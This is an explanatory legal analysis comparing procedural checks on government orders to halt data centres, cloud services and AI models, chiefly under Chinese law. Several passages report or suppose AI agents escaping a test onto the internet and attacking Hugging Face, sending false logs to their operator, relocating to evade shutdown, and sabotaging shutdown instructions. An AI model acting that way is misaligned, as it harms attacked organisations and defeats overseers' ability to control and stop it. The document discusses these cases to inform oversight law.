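# Procedural checks on orders to halt computing in China, the United States and the European Union

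## What is a compute halt order, and what checks can be placed on one?

A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop running computing equipment, a cloud service or an AI model, either temporarily or permanently. The company that receives it, called the operator, may own the machines, rent them out or run software on them. Regulators have used comparable powers for decades against aircraft, mines, factories and contaminated food, but applying them to computing is newer. China, the United States and the European Union differ in what an official must do before giving the order, what the operator can do about it afterwards, and who bears the cost.

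The word "binding" excludes voluntary delays. OpenAI delayed its GPT 5.6 model in June 2026 at the US government's request, but *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of powers to stop dangerous machines, traces that delay to voluntary agreements. The definition also excludes control before release, which affects any comparison with China, where AI companies generally build the state's restrictions into a model before releasing it (Japan Today, *U.S. order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism*). Counting only halt orders would therefore understate the Chinese government's control. An order that only limits who may use a system can fall within the definition, because it can work as a halt. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models for every customer after the US government barred foreign nationals from them (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic shuts down Mythos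 access after sweeping U.S. order*, 2026).

### A building, a cloud service or a model

A data centre is a building full of servers with its own power supply and cooling. Halting one stops everything inside, including the work of tenants who have nothing to do with the problem. Chinese authorities targeted buildings of this kind when they closed cryptocurrency mines in 2021. An order to the electricity company may not stop the machines, so the government has to reach whoever runs the building. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), points to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on back-up power. Some emergency orders aimed at data centres are not halt orders. An American electricity order, described in October in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*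 (Combs, 2026), allowed a distributor to move large customers onto back-up power, which reduces the load on the grid but lets the computers keep running.

A cloud service rents out computing over the internet. A government can order the provider to shut down the whole service or to cut off one customer. A provider may run its service from dozens of buildings and share some of them with other providers, so an order against a service rarely affects the same people as an order against a building.

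An AI model is software, a very large file of numbers that servers use to produce answers. Halting one model lets the rest of the data centre keep running, though it may cut off many users at once. But as Colgan and colleagues note, a developer cannot shut down copies that already run on equipment it does not control. AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks through other software, are also hard to halt with a single order. Perez counts six places where someone can interrupt an agent, and different companies typically control those places. If the developer stops the model from producing anything further, other programs may still carry out the instructions the model has already sent. A government may therefore need to send several orders to several operators, and if each operator has a right to be heard first, the full halt must wait for the slowest hearing.

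### Why hours can matter

The damage from a cyberattack grows while the attacker's machines run. In July 2026, during a test of OpenAI's models, some 700 AI agents got out onto the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Perez reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. No government issued an order, but if Hugging Face had failed to stop the attack, the obvious next step would have been to halt the computing at its source.

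Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an order would be needed. A mid-sized company adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments. It sends false logs to the company running it. The original developer has no control over the adapted version, so the remaining option is to stop the facility. If the data-centre operator refuses or cannot be reached, a court order could resolve this, but it would take time.

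Speed matters most when the authorities already know which machines to stop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues for an emergency shutdown capacity and treats data centres as easy targets; a system that has spread across personal computers would be far harder to stop. Colgan and colleagues add that shutting down machines is unlikely to work on an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can find it and issue an order. The July attack took four days to trace. An afternoon spent writing down the reasons for an order adds little to a delay of that length, but it may matter a great deal once investigators have an address and a rack number.

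### Five checks, in order of time

Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil*, a commentary on the US Constitution, describes the rules of fair procedure as protection against "mistaken or unjustified deprivation" of life, liberty or property. The rules do not forbid deprivation itself. Similarly, a government with good grounds for a halt order can satisfy all five checks and still halt the computing.

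**Notice with reasons** tells the operator what to stop, under which law and on what facts. The operator can then comply narrowly, by cutting off one customer instead of a whole building, and knows what to contest. The requirement also means the official must have reasons for the order. Giving reasons with the order delays it by perhaps a few hours, but giving advance notice and time to fix the problem delays it far longer. Under the American law on surface coal mining, printed in the U.S. Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining*, the government must respond to a violation that threatens no imminent harm by allowing a reasonable time for repair, up to ninety days, and offering a public hearing. It orders the mine to stop only if the mine still has not complied.

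**A hearing**, held before or after the order takes effect, lets the operator answer the government's case. It can catch factual errors, such as an order that names the wrong customer or cites a flaw that engineers have already repaired. The operator also knows what else depends on the machines. Perez gives the example of process plants, where an abrupt loss of power can cause the very release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Halting a cloud service that holds hospital records poses a milder version of the same problem. A prior hearing might take days by exchange of letters, or months with expert witnesses. Emergencies are the usual exception to holding the hearing first. American agencies, for example, may seize and destroy contaminated food before any hearing, an approach called "action first, review later" in LSU Law's *Emergency Decisionmaking*.

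**Publication** tells customers that they must move their work and lets competitors see whether the government treats similar companies alike. It is the most direct check on political misuse, because nobody can compare a secret order with other orders. Posting an order takes minutes. The government may have good reason to withhold some details for a while, such as a software flaw that attackers could still exploit, but it can publish the rest of the order immediately and add those details later.

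**Judicial review** is a court's examination of whether the order was lawful, and interim relief is the court's temporary suspension of the order until it decides. Interim relief matters because a full case can easily outlast the halt. How much these checks slow a halt depends on whether the regulator must go to court before it or the operator must go to court after it. Perez explains that an American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor must ask a court to do it. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, effective for up to sixty days, where a lawsuit is impracticable. Interim relief can lead a judge to restart a system that really was dangerous. It can also do little for the operator if the regulator replaces the suspended order. When a court suspended a six-month ban on deepwater drilling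 in 2010, the US Interior Department withdrew the ban and issued another to the same effect, and an appeals court did not find this to be contempt.

**Compensation** comes last, often years after the order. It can be paid for an unlawful order, or for a lawful one that benefits everybody but whose costs fall on a single company. It doesn't slow a halt, although an official whose budget must cover it may hesitate before signing.

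### Checks before the halt and checks after it

A check necessarily delays a halt only if officials must complete it before the machines stop. A hearing held a week after the shutdown, for example, does not delay the halt.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a powerful AI system after determining that a serious incident had occurred, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The other checks would apply only after the order was issued. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but asking would not suspend the order. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as refusal. The company could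 also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The company would have to tell users what was happening as far as practicable, and the Secretary would have to report to Congress. The bill has no compensation clause and does not require the order to be published. It was still in committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

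US coal mining law provides a precedent for halting an operation before holding a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld orders that stopped a mine immediately. According to the official summary in U.S. Reports, it did so because public health and safety required swift action, the law set specific criteria for the orders, and a prompt hearing followed.

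Checks made after a halt begins cannot restore the days already lost, and a slow one may come only after the halt is over. Perez proposes that emergency orders against computing infrastructure state their reasons and the conditions for restarting, and lapse after a short period unless the government shows afresh that they are necessary. With an expiry date, the government must justify keeping the machines off, so the operator does not have to win a case to restart them.

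### The claim about China

A common claim holds that China halts computing faster than the United States or Europe because it lacks these checks. Checks that come after a halt take no time beforehand, but the stronger form of the claim is that officials slow down because they anticipate them. If an official expects a lawsuit, lawyers review the draft order, departments argue about which of them has the power to issue it, and the evidence has to be good enough for a judge who will read it later. On this view, moving checks to after the halt does not remove the delay. A Chinese official who fears neither a judge nor a bill for damages can act on a suspicion the same afternoon but, by the same argument, can also act by mistake, as a favour to a competitor or to punish a company for its politics.

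According to Perez's chronology, China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX airliner on 11 March 2019, the European regulator did so on 12 March and the American one on 13 March. For computing, Colgan and colleagues conclude that no American official, federal or state, could both quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control.

Neither fact shows that checks cause the delay. The American grounding order took effect immediately and needed no court approval, so a prior hearing cannot explain the two days. Part of what Colgan and colleagues describe is a different obstacle, uncertain or untested authority, which will slow an official however few hearings the law requires. Perez finds that American agencies in almost every regulated field, from aviation to export control, can issue an order first and face court review later, but that no American law written for AI gives anyone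 the power to stop a running system. A fair test must compare orders given under clear powers on both sides and look for the particular check that delayed one of them.

### An 18-day halt in figures

Suppose an operator rents out 10,000 AI chips at $2 an hour each, around the clock, and a government halts the business for 18 days. The operator loses $480,000 in revenue a day, or $8.64 million in total. Rent, wages, loan payments and other running costs continue at $150,000 a day, or $2.7 million over the 18 days.

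Without the halt, the operator would have taken in $8.64 million, paid $2.7 million in costs and kept $5.94 million. With the halt, it takes in nothing and still pays the $2.7 million, so it ends up $8.64 million worse off. It would be wrong to add the costs to the lost revenue, because the operator pays them either way. A law that covers only continuing expenses would award $2.7 million, and a law that puts the operator back where it would have been would award the full $8.64 million.

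The timing of the checks also changes the figures. A prior hearing ten days after notice would let the operator earn another $4.8 million before any halt, but would leave a dangerous program running for those ten days if the government's suspicion was right. On the timetable of the AI Kill Switch Act, a successful request for reconsideration would end a mistaken halt by the seventh day and limit the loss to $3.36 million. The bill would not cover this operator, however, because it applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system, and this operator takes in about $175 million. The coal-mining law required a public hearing within 30 days of the order, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia v. Andrus*. A hearing on the thirtieth day would open twelve days after the chips had restarted.

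## What must Chinese officials do before they shut down a data centre or cloud service?

Chinese officials who shut down a cloud service to punish its operator must first offer the operator a hearing, which alone can delay the halt by more than two weeks. If they treat the same shutdown as an emergency measure, they can order it the same day without hearing the operator. They can also summon a manager and tell the company to stop, possibly without issuing a formal order. Chinese law therefore sets some demanding procedures, but officials have wide discretion to avoid them by choosing another route.

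### Who can order what

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed the three main statutes, which are the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Emergency Response Law. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the Telecommunications Regulations. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, translates the version in force since 1 January 2026. The revised Emergency Response Law took effect on 1 November 2024.

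| Provision | Who acts | Trigger | What officials can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Art. 63 | The responsible regulator | In severe cases, selling key network equipment that has not passed security testing | Suspension of business, loss of licence |
| Cybersecurity Law, Arts. 64, 65 and 69 | The responsible regulator | Skipping identity checks, breaking the rules on security testing or on publishing flaws, or leaving banned content online, if the operator refuses to correct it or the case is serious | Suspension of business, closure of a site or app, loss of licence |
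| Cybersecurity Law, Art. 67 | The responsible regulator | Critical infrastructure using a product that has not passed a national security review | An end to using the product |
| Cybersecurity Law, Art. 60 | The State Council, by decision or approval | National security, public order or a major public security incident | Temporary limits on network communications in a region |
| Data Security Law | The responsible regulator | Refusal to correct data-security failings, a large leak, or a breach of the rules on "core" data that endangers the state | Suspension of business, loss of licence |
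| Telecommunications Regulations | The industry ministry or a provincial telecom authority | In serious cases, operating without a licence or beyond its terms | Suspension of business |
| Emergency Response Law, Art. 73 | The government leading the response | A natural disaster, an accident or a public health emergency | A ban on using equipment, closure of premises, suspension of business |
| Emergency Response Law, Art. 74 | The government leading the response | A public security incident | Official control of buildings, equipment and power supply in an area |

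The Cybersecurity Law defines a network operator as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides a service over one, so a data centre, a cloud company and the developer of an online AI model can all receive these orders. But most of the law's powers to suspend a business concern content, identity checks and security testing, and are poorly suited to stopping dangerous computing. Under Article 61, a data centre that neglects its basic security duties faces only fines, of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) in the worst cases. Under Article 66, a company that carries out cyberattacks faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan and the staff responsible face detention, but the article does not let officials suspend the business.

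The Data Security Law partly fills this gap when the failing concerns data. In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing power and calls for closer monitoring of risks, but it creates no separate power to stop a model.

The rank of the official who must act varies widely. The State Council must authorise limits on network communications across a region. According to LexisNexis' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024), county governments take charge first in an emergency, so a fairly junior government can close a data centre in its district.

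Revoking a licence may require two agencies. To rent out data-centre or cloud capacity in China, a company needs a telecom licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) or a provincial telecom authority. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services and data, may investigate the company but cannot revoke a licence that it did not issue. Wang Yuwei and Zhao Lei, two Chinese lawyers discussing the 2022 draft of the CAC's enforcement rules, explain that the CAC must hand its evidence to the agency that granted the licence.

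Officials may be able to cut Chinese users off from a service hosted abroad without ordering its operator to do anything. Under Article 52 of the Cybersecurity Law, if officials find banned information coming from outside the country, they are to notify "relevant institutions" to block it.

### The penalty route

The Administrative Penalty Law governs how officials impose administrative penalties, which are punishments for breaking administrative rules. The law's list of penalties includes suspending a business, closing it and revoking its licence, according to the translation in China Justice Observer's *Administrative Penalty Law of China (2021)* (2021).

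A ministry cannot create a shutdown penalty in its own rules. Where no statute or State Council regulation covers the conduct, ministry rules can provide only for a warning, public criticism or a limited fine. Officials may not base a penalty on unpublished rules, and Article 40 forbids a penalty if the facts are unclear or the evidence is insufficient. An official who merely suspects that a cloud customer is dangerous therefore cannot lawfully suspend the provider as a penalty.

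After gathering evidence, officials must tell the operator what action they propose, the facts behind it and the rule that allows it, and let the operator reply. If they intend to suspend or close the business or revoke a licence, they must also tell the operator that it can ask for a hearing. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) sets the hearing rules. The operator has five working days to ask for a hearing, and officials must announce the time and place at least seven working days ahead. An official who did not investigate the case presides, and the operator can object to anyone with a direct interest in it. The investigators present their evidence, and the operator may bring one or two representatives to question it. The agency must base its decision on the hearing transcript.

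The official who presides over the hearing comes from the agency seeking the penalty, or was at least appointed by it, so the hearing is no substitute for an independent court. However, the agency must show the operator its evidence before the shutdown.

Only some penalties carry an automatic right to a hearing. The list includes revoking a licence but not suspending one, and stopping production but not restricting it. An order to run a data centre at half capacity would therefore carry no automatic right to a hearing, and neither would a month's suspension of its telecom licence. The list also does not name closing a website or app, which the Cybersecurity Law treats as a separate measure. An operator could argue that any of these is one of the "other relatively heavy" penalties that the list also covers, but the agency rules on that argument first.

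The CAC's own procedures for applying these rules, issued on 18 March 2023, took effect on 1 June. WilmerHale's *China's CAC Promulgates Administrative Law Enforcement Procedures* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists the stages as opening a case, investigating, holding a hearing, deciding and carrying out the decision. According to China Justice Observer, the procedures also give the operator a right to be heard and to defend itself. The CAC's earlier procedures, from 2017, covered only online content. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, reported that the 2022 draft extended them to cybersecurity, data security and personal information, but adopted only some of the newer requirements of the Administrative Penalty Law. That law binds the CAC whether or not the CAC's procedures repeat its requirements.

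While they prepare the hearing, officials can address a danger by ordering the operator to correct the violation, for instance by cutting off one customer. The hearing rule does not delay this order, because the law treats it as accompanying a penalty and does not include it in the list of penalties. The operator has a strong reason to comply, since under several articles of the Cybersecurity Law, refusing allows the regulator to suspend the whole business.

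Officials who skip a required step face discipline, and the penalty is invalid if the breach of procedure is serious and obvious. Neither consequence restarts the machines quickly, because under Article 73 the penalty normally stays in force while the operator challenges it before a higher agency or in court.

### The emergency route

The Emergency Response Law covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and public security incidents that strike suddenly and cause, or may cause, serious harm to society. It does not list AI, but under Article 59 of the Cybersecurity Law, officials handle emergencies that result from cyber incidents according to the Emergency Response Law or the work-safety law. An AI agent that disables hospital systems would probably qualify as an emergency, while one that copies a company's customer list probably would not, although the phrase "may cause"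 leaves officials a lot of discretion.

Wei (2024) compares the two drafts of the revised law with the final Chinese text. After an accident, Article 73 lets the government in charge ban the use of equipment, close premises and suspend business activity that could spread the harm. This clause dates from the 2007 law, and China Daily (2019) translated it as "prohibiting or restricting the use of the relevant equipment and facilities". After a public security incident, Article 74 lets the government take control of buildings, equipment and the electricity supply in a particular area. Officials can therefore ban the use of servers as well as cut their power, so a data centre cannot avoid a shutdown by switching to back-up generators.

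Neither article requires officials to give the operator advance notice or a hearing. The hearing rules apply only to penalties, which punish violations. A government that closes a data centre to contain an accident is not accusing the operator of anything, so it can argue that the Administrative Penalty Law does not apply. The operator's access to a hearing therefore depends on whether officials describe the shutdown as punishment or protection, even though the servers stop in both cases.

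Officials using this route must, under Article 72, start the response immediately, report to the government above them, and specify the incident, its level, the measures and their expected duration. Article 10 requires measures to be proportionate to the harm. Where several would work, officials must choose the one that best protects the rights of companies and individuals. If cutting off one customer would contain the danger, officials have no good legal reason to close the whole data centre. They must promptly send their orders to the standing committee of the local people's congress for its records. When the threat is under control, they must announce the end of the response and lift the measures.

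Officials owe almost all of these duties to senior officials, the local legislature or the public, and the operator has no part in them. The time limit is also weak. The second draft required officials to state the duration of the response, but lawmakers changed this to an "expected" duration in the final text. The operator learns when the government hopes to finish, but the halt does not lapse on that date. However, lawmakers strengthened the rules on ending a response by adding a duty to announce that it is over.

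Article 78 obliges companies in the affected area to obey the government's orders, but Article 98 provides for punishment only if the order they disobey was issued "according to law", a phrase that lawmakers added in the second draft. A company that thinks an order unlawful could in principle refuse it and defend itself later, but it would have to be very sure of its case while the authorities controlled its building. Officials face risks too, since Article 95 provides for discipline if they act too late or handle an emergency improperly and harm results.

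Officials can also use a shorter procedure on national security grounds, even if there has been no accident. Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law allows temporary limits on network communications in a region to protect national security or public order. The article's only safeguard is that the State Council must decide on or approve the measure. Such a limit could cut a data centre off from its customers while its chips kept running. If ordinary emergency measures fail, the State Council or the legislature can declare a formal state of emergency, and the legislature's standing committee can then write special rules for it.

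Article 67, on products that have not passed a national security review, differs in that officials send the stop-use order to the buyer, for example a power company that rents an unapproved cloud service. Only the buyer has the right to reply, because it is the one officials are punishing, even though the cloud company loses the contract.

The emergency law also penalises an operator that ignored a known hazard if a fairly large or worse emergency followed. Article 96 directs officials to order a halt to its business, suspend or revoke its permits, and fine it up to 1 million yuan in the most serious cases. Because this is a penalty, the operator regains its right to a hearing before its business is suspended. The Administrative Penalty Law calls for quick and heavier punishment of people who break emergency measures, but that does not expressly cancel the hearing.

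### Summonses and oral instructions

Chinese regulators often begin by talking to the operator. Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law lets provincial or national departments summon an operator's legal representative or chief manager if they find a significant security risk or if an incident has occurred. The operator must then take the measures the department requires and remove the danger. The article refers to "prescribed authorities and procedures" but does not itself require a hearing or a written decision with reasons.

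A summons to an interview can also form part of a penalty case. The CAC's 2017 procedures listed both the interview and the hearing as stages before a decision, according to a summary by China Justice Observer. An operator in a penalty case can therefore expect a written decision. If there is no penalty case, the manager may agree at the interview to suspend the service, and the company's own announcement of "maintenance" may be the only public record.

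Oral instructions leave even less of a record. An official phones the operator, names the service that should stop and perhaps mentions the company's next licence renewal. Chinese financial regulators have long steered banks this way, a practice known as "window guidance". The call needs no legal force, because the operator knows that the same official, or a colleague, can inspect its identity checks, fine it or start a suspension case. The operator may well lose less by complying immediately than by winning a hearing three weeks later.

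An unwritten order removes most of the checks. The operator has no statement of reasons to answer, and competitors cannot tell whether officials treated them alike. The operator will also find it hard to sue, since Chinese courts review specific official decisions and it may be unable to prove that anyone made one. Officials save time by not putting the order in writing, but a manager may misunderstand what has to stop, and the agency cannot easily prove later that it acted promptly.

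Such informal instructions leave few documents, so it is difficult to say how common they are. They are not unique to China, since OpenAI also delayed GPT 5.6 after an informal request from the US government. The important question in either country is whether the company could have refused without expecting punishment. A Chinese operator that depends on a licence and faces frequent inspections has little reason to think it could.

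### Secrecy and what the public learns

On paper, both written routes require considerable publicity. Agencies must publish penalty decisions that have a certain social impact, and Article 70 of the Cybersecurity Law requires violations to be entered in credit records and made public. Hearings are open unless they involve state secrets, trade secrets or personal privacy. In an emergency, governments must promptly release their decisions and orders. The revised emergency law also prohibits officials from concealing information or obstructing others who report it, as China Daily's *New law aims to ensure timely, accurate reporting on emergencies* (2024) noted when the legislature adopted the law.

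Secrecy can override much of this. Both drafts of the emergency law contained an article that placed state secrets and internal work secrets about emergencies under the secrecy rules. According to Wei's comparison, the final law has no such article, but China's separate state secrets law still applies. Networks that handle state secrets must follow the secrecy rules as well as the Cybersecurity Law, and the Central Military Commission regulates military networks on its own. An AI data centre with defence customers could therefore close with very little public explanation.

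The government also has considerable control over what others may publish. Article 8 of the emergency law requires officials to "guide" news coverage and journalists to report accurately and impartially. The Express Tribune reported in 2024 that media analysts thought this could tighten restrictions on reporting. Anyone who knowingly spreads false information about an emergency can lose a licence if the consequences are serious. Security researchers must follow state rules when they publish details of a software flaw or an attack, and under Article 65 of the Cybersecurity Law the authorities can shut down their business for a serious violation.

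When officials halt a cloud service, its customers will usually notice within minutes. They depend on the agency to learn the reason, because outsiders who might check its account face legal risks. Officials who order a halt by telephone publish nothing, and legally there is no formal decision for them to disclose.

### One shutdown by both routes

Suppose a Chinese company runs a cloud service through which customers' AI agents send messages. The company knows that one customer's agent has been sending malicious programs to hospitals. It breaches Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law by not cutting that customer off. Article 69 allows the regulator to suspend the business if the company refuses to correct the violation or the case is serious.

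On the penalty route, CAC officials open a case and collect evidence, which might take days or months. They can order the company to disconnect the customer as soon as they have established the violation. Suppose the company refuses, and on Monday 2 March 2026 the officials notify it that they intend to suspend the whole service and that it can ask for a hearing. If the company waits until the last permitted day, Monday 9 March, to ask, the officials cannot hold the hearing before Wednesday 18 March, even if they schedule it that same afternoon. They could sign the suspension on the evening of the hearing, 16 days after the notice. If the company asked on the first day instead, the hearing could take place as early as 11 March.

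A company with the $480,000 daily revenue of the earlier example would take in $7.68 million over those 16 days. But if it still refused to disconnect the customer, the hospitals would be under attack the whole time.

On the emergency route, the hospitals report on the morning of 2 March that their systems are failing, and the local government decides that the cyber incident has caused an emergency. If it judges the incident to be an accident, it uses Article 73 to order the company to stop the equipment. If it judges the incident to be a deliberate attack, it uses Article 74 to take control of the building and its power. It reports to the government above it, states how long it expects the measures to last, and can shut off the servers by the afternoon. The company has had no formal chance to explain that the malicious programs came from one customer, or that an abrupt shutdown would also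 cut off a clinic that uses the same service.

The government must then publish the order, send it to the local people's congress and lift it once the danger has passed. If officials later decide to punish the company for ignoring the hazard, they must follow the penalty route and offer a hearing before they suspend the business. By then the servers may have been off for weeks, and the hearing would address the new penalty, not whether the government was right to switch them off on 2 March.

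## Can a Chinese operator get a court to review a halt order?

A Chinese company can usually sue over a written order to shut down its servers, but the servers normally stay off until the case ends. A court must leave even an unlawful order in force if lifting it would seriously harm the public interest. The legislature has barred any court challenge to the result of a data security review.

Administrative litigation is the only way Chinese citizens and companies can sue the state, according to *An Alternate Vision* (2021), a student article in the Columbia Journal of Transnational Law on how Chinese courts apply the Cybersecurity Law. The National People's Congress' *Administrative Litigation Law of the People's Republic of China (2017 Revision)* governs these suits.

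### Which orders a court must accept

Article 12 of the litigation law lists the decisions that people can challenge in court. The first item covers orders to suspend business and the suspension or revocation of a licence, so a company can clearly sue over most shutdowns imposed as penalties, including the month-long licence suspension that carries no automatic right to a hearing. The list does not name emergency shutdowns, but it covers compulsory measures (such as seizing property), interference with a company's freedom to run its business, and any other infringement of property rights. A company that thinks officials closed it to help a competitor can sue under a separate item on abuse of official power to restrict competition.

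Under Article 25, anyone with an interest in a decision can sue, even if officials addressed it to somebody else. A cloud company could therefore at least ask a court to review an order that made its customer stop using an unapproved service.

Article 13 excludes several kinds of decision. One is state action "in national defense and foreign affairs, among others", which might cover a halt imposed on a foreign-owned data centre in retaliation for another country's sanctions. Another is any rule or order that applies generally. If a province announces the closure of all cryptocurrency mines, a mine owner cannot sue until officials apply the announcement to that mine. The owner can then sue over that decision and ask the court to examine the announcement as part of the case. If the judges find the announcement illegal, they disregard it in that case and send recommendations to the authority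 that issued it, but they cannot strike it down.

The Supreme People's Court's interpretation of the law (2018) also excludes suits over "administrative guidance", preparatory steps and acts with no legal effect outside the government. An official who telephones an operator and suggests that it suspend a service can later call this guidance, which makes an oral halt even harder to challenge. Courts also refuse suits over a higher agency's supervision of a lower one. If a ministry in Beijing presses a provincial telecom authority to close a data centre, the operator can sue the authority but not the ministry.

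The interpretation also excludes police action that the Criminal Procedure Law expressly authorises. Police who seize a company's servers as evidence of a crime can stop its business as completely as a suspension order would, but the company cannot challenge the seizure in an administrative suit.

*An Alternate Vision* classifies the CAC as a Communist Party agency, but the litigation law covers organisations that a law or regulation empowers to act, as well as administrative agencies. An operator should therefore be able to sue over a suspension that the CAC issues under the Cybersecurity Law, but could not sue over a Party directive to the CAC.

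### The finality clause for data security reviews

Article 24 of the Data Security Law, translated in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), provides for national security reviews of data processing and makes the resulting decisions final. A finality clause like this one prevents a challenge in court. *PRC Data Security Law* (2021), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, concludes that a company has no remedy in China against such a decision and notes that the law sets no procedure for the review. An operator could therefore be unable to sue over a decision that it had no guaranteed chance to influence.

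Article 13 of the litigation law gives the clause effect by barring suits over decisions that "the law" makes final. Its other articles refer to "laws and regulations", so the narrower wording suggests that only the legislature can write a finality clause. If so, the CAC could not block suits over its own decisions by adding such a clause to its rules.

The finality clause could cover many kinds of halt orders. According to China Justice Observer, data security reviews apply to data processing that affects or may affect national security, and running an AI model or a cloud service always involves processing data. A review of a model being trained on a province's health records could end in an order to stop the training. Zhao and Liu (2025), in *Research on the implementation dilemma of data security review and countermeasures*, find that the rules do not clearly define who conducts these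 reviews or what they cover, and that effects on national security are hard to measure. Under the finality clause, no court can settle those questions when an operator disputes them.

However, the clause covers only review decisions, not other orders under the Data Security Law. *Opening a New Chapter in Data Security Governance* (Duan, Cai and Hu, 2021) describes the penalties for giving data to a foreign court or police force without permission. If the consequences are serious, officials can fine the company up to 5 million yuan, suspend its business or revoke its licence. These are ordinary penalties, and the company can sue over them. If officials suspend a company for ignoring a review decision, the company could challenge the suspension, but the court would probably treat the review decision as settled and consider only whether the company had disobeyed it.

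It is less clear whether the clause also covers cybersecurity reviews, an older procedure under different rules. SESEC's *China's Cybersecurity Review System* (2025), a report by a European project on Chinese standards, explains that an operator can apply for a review or officials can start one. These reviews originally covered purchases by operators of critical infrastructure. Bird & Bird's *China updated its cybersecurity review regime* reports that revised rules extended them to data processing by online platforms that affects or may affect national security, which is nearly the same test as in the Data Security Law. The law firm also mentions speculation that officials drafted the extension to justify a review they had already begun. An operator could argue that it can still challenge a cybersecurity review in court because the Cybersecurity Law has no finality clause. The regulator could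 reply that any review of data processing is a data security review, even if it is called a cybersecurity review.

Chinese law still allows some national security cases to go to court. Zhong Lun's *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, another law firm's guide, lists hearings, administrative reconsideration and litigation among the procedures of the state security bodies that enforce the Anti-Espionage Law. On paper, a company that these bodies penalise over espionage has more legal remedies than one that fails a data security review.

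### The order stays in force during the case

Under Article 56 of the litigation law, a suit does not suspend the order. The court must suspend it if the agency thinks this is necessary, if another law requires it, or if the court finds that carrying out the order would cause major damage to the national or public interest. Otherwise the operator has to apply for a suspension, and the court must find that the halt will cause irreparable losses and that suspending the order will not damage the national or public interest.

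Lost rental income from AI chips may not count as irreparable, since the state could repay it later. The operator has a stronger case if the halt will destroy data or bankrupt the company before judgment. Even then, the agency can defeat the application on the second condition by describing the machines as a danger to the public. The operator's best argument may be that the halt itself harms the public. A clinic that depends on the same cloud service could support this argument by applying for a suspension itself, which Article 56 allows interested parties to do. If the court refuses, the operator can ask once for reconsideration.

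The 18-day halt in the earlier example would probably end before the court had seen the agency's evidence. Even a court that accepts the case on the day of filing has five days to send the complaint to the agency, which then has 15 days to reply with its evidence. The court must normally rule within six months. The losing side has 15 days to appeal, and the appeal court has three months to decide. The first judgment takes effect only if nobody appeals, so an agency that loses can keep the machines off by appealing. Without extensions, the process can take about nine and a half months. At $480,000 a day, an operator that stayed shut throughout would lose about $137 million in revenue.

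Administrative reconsideration is a faster alternative to suing, in which a government body, usually a higher one, reviews the decision. The operator can normally choose either route, although some laws and regulations require reconsideration first. The reviewing body normally has 60 days to decide, and it can examine whether the order was sensible as well as lawful. If the operator loses or the reviewing body misses its deadline, the operator has 15 days to sue, compared with six months if it sues directly.

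A reviewing body that upholds the order becomes a defendant alongside the original agency in any later suit, which gives it a reason to read the file carefully. However, it belongs to the same government as that agency, and if the order followed instructions from higher officials, the reviewing body may already have approved it informally.

### What the judges can examine

If the case does reach judgment, Article 34 requires the agency to prove that its decision was lawful, and the court treats evidence that the agency submits late without good reason as nonexistent. The agency may not collect new evidence from the operator or witnesses during the case. The court may not obtain evidence to show that the decision was lawful if the agency lacked that evidence when it acted. However, if the operator raises points that it did not raise before the decision, the agency can add evidence with the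 court's permission.

These rules matter for the claim that Chinese officials can halt computing on a suspicion. If officials close a data centre and find proof of the danger only a week later, they should lose in court, even though they were right about the danger. Whether this slows officials in practice depends on how seriously they take the risk of losing.

The court must cancel an order if the main evidence is insufficient or if the agency misapplied the law, broke the required procedure, exceeded or abused its powers, or acted in an evidently inappropriate way. It can also reduce an evidently inappropriate penalty, for example by shortening a suspension. If the court tells the agency to decide again, the agency may not issue basically the same order on the same facts and reasons. This rule targets tactics like the US Interior Department's replacement drilling ban of 2010, but an agency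 can avoid it by finding a new reason.

Article 74 contains the main exception. If cancelling an unlawful order would cause significant damage to the national or public interest, the court declares the order unlawful but leaves it in force. A court could therefore find that officials had no power to close a data centre but leave the closure in place because it considered the machines dangerous. The court also declares an order unlawful without cancelling it if the agency made only a minor procedural mistake that did not affect the operator's rights. If the halt has already ended, the court can only declare the order unlawful and require remedial measures or compensation.

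### How independent the courts are

Article 4 requires courts to decide administrative cases without interference from "any administrative agency, social group, or individual". The list does not name the Communist Party. *An Alternate Vision* describes how the Party controls the courts through its political-legal committees, which coordinate the courts, police and prosecutors. Local committees influence judicial policy and sometimes the outcome of particular cases. According to the paper, Party-led reforms since 2012 have made the courts more uniform and protected judges better, but the courts still lack independence from the Party.

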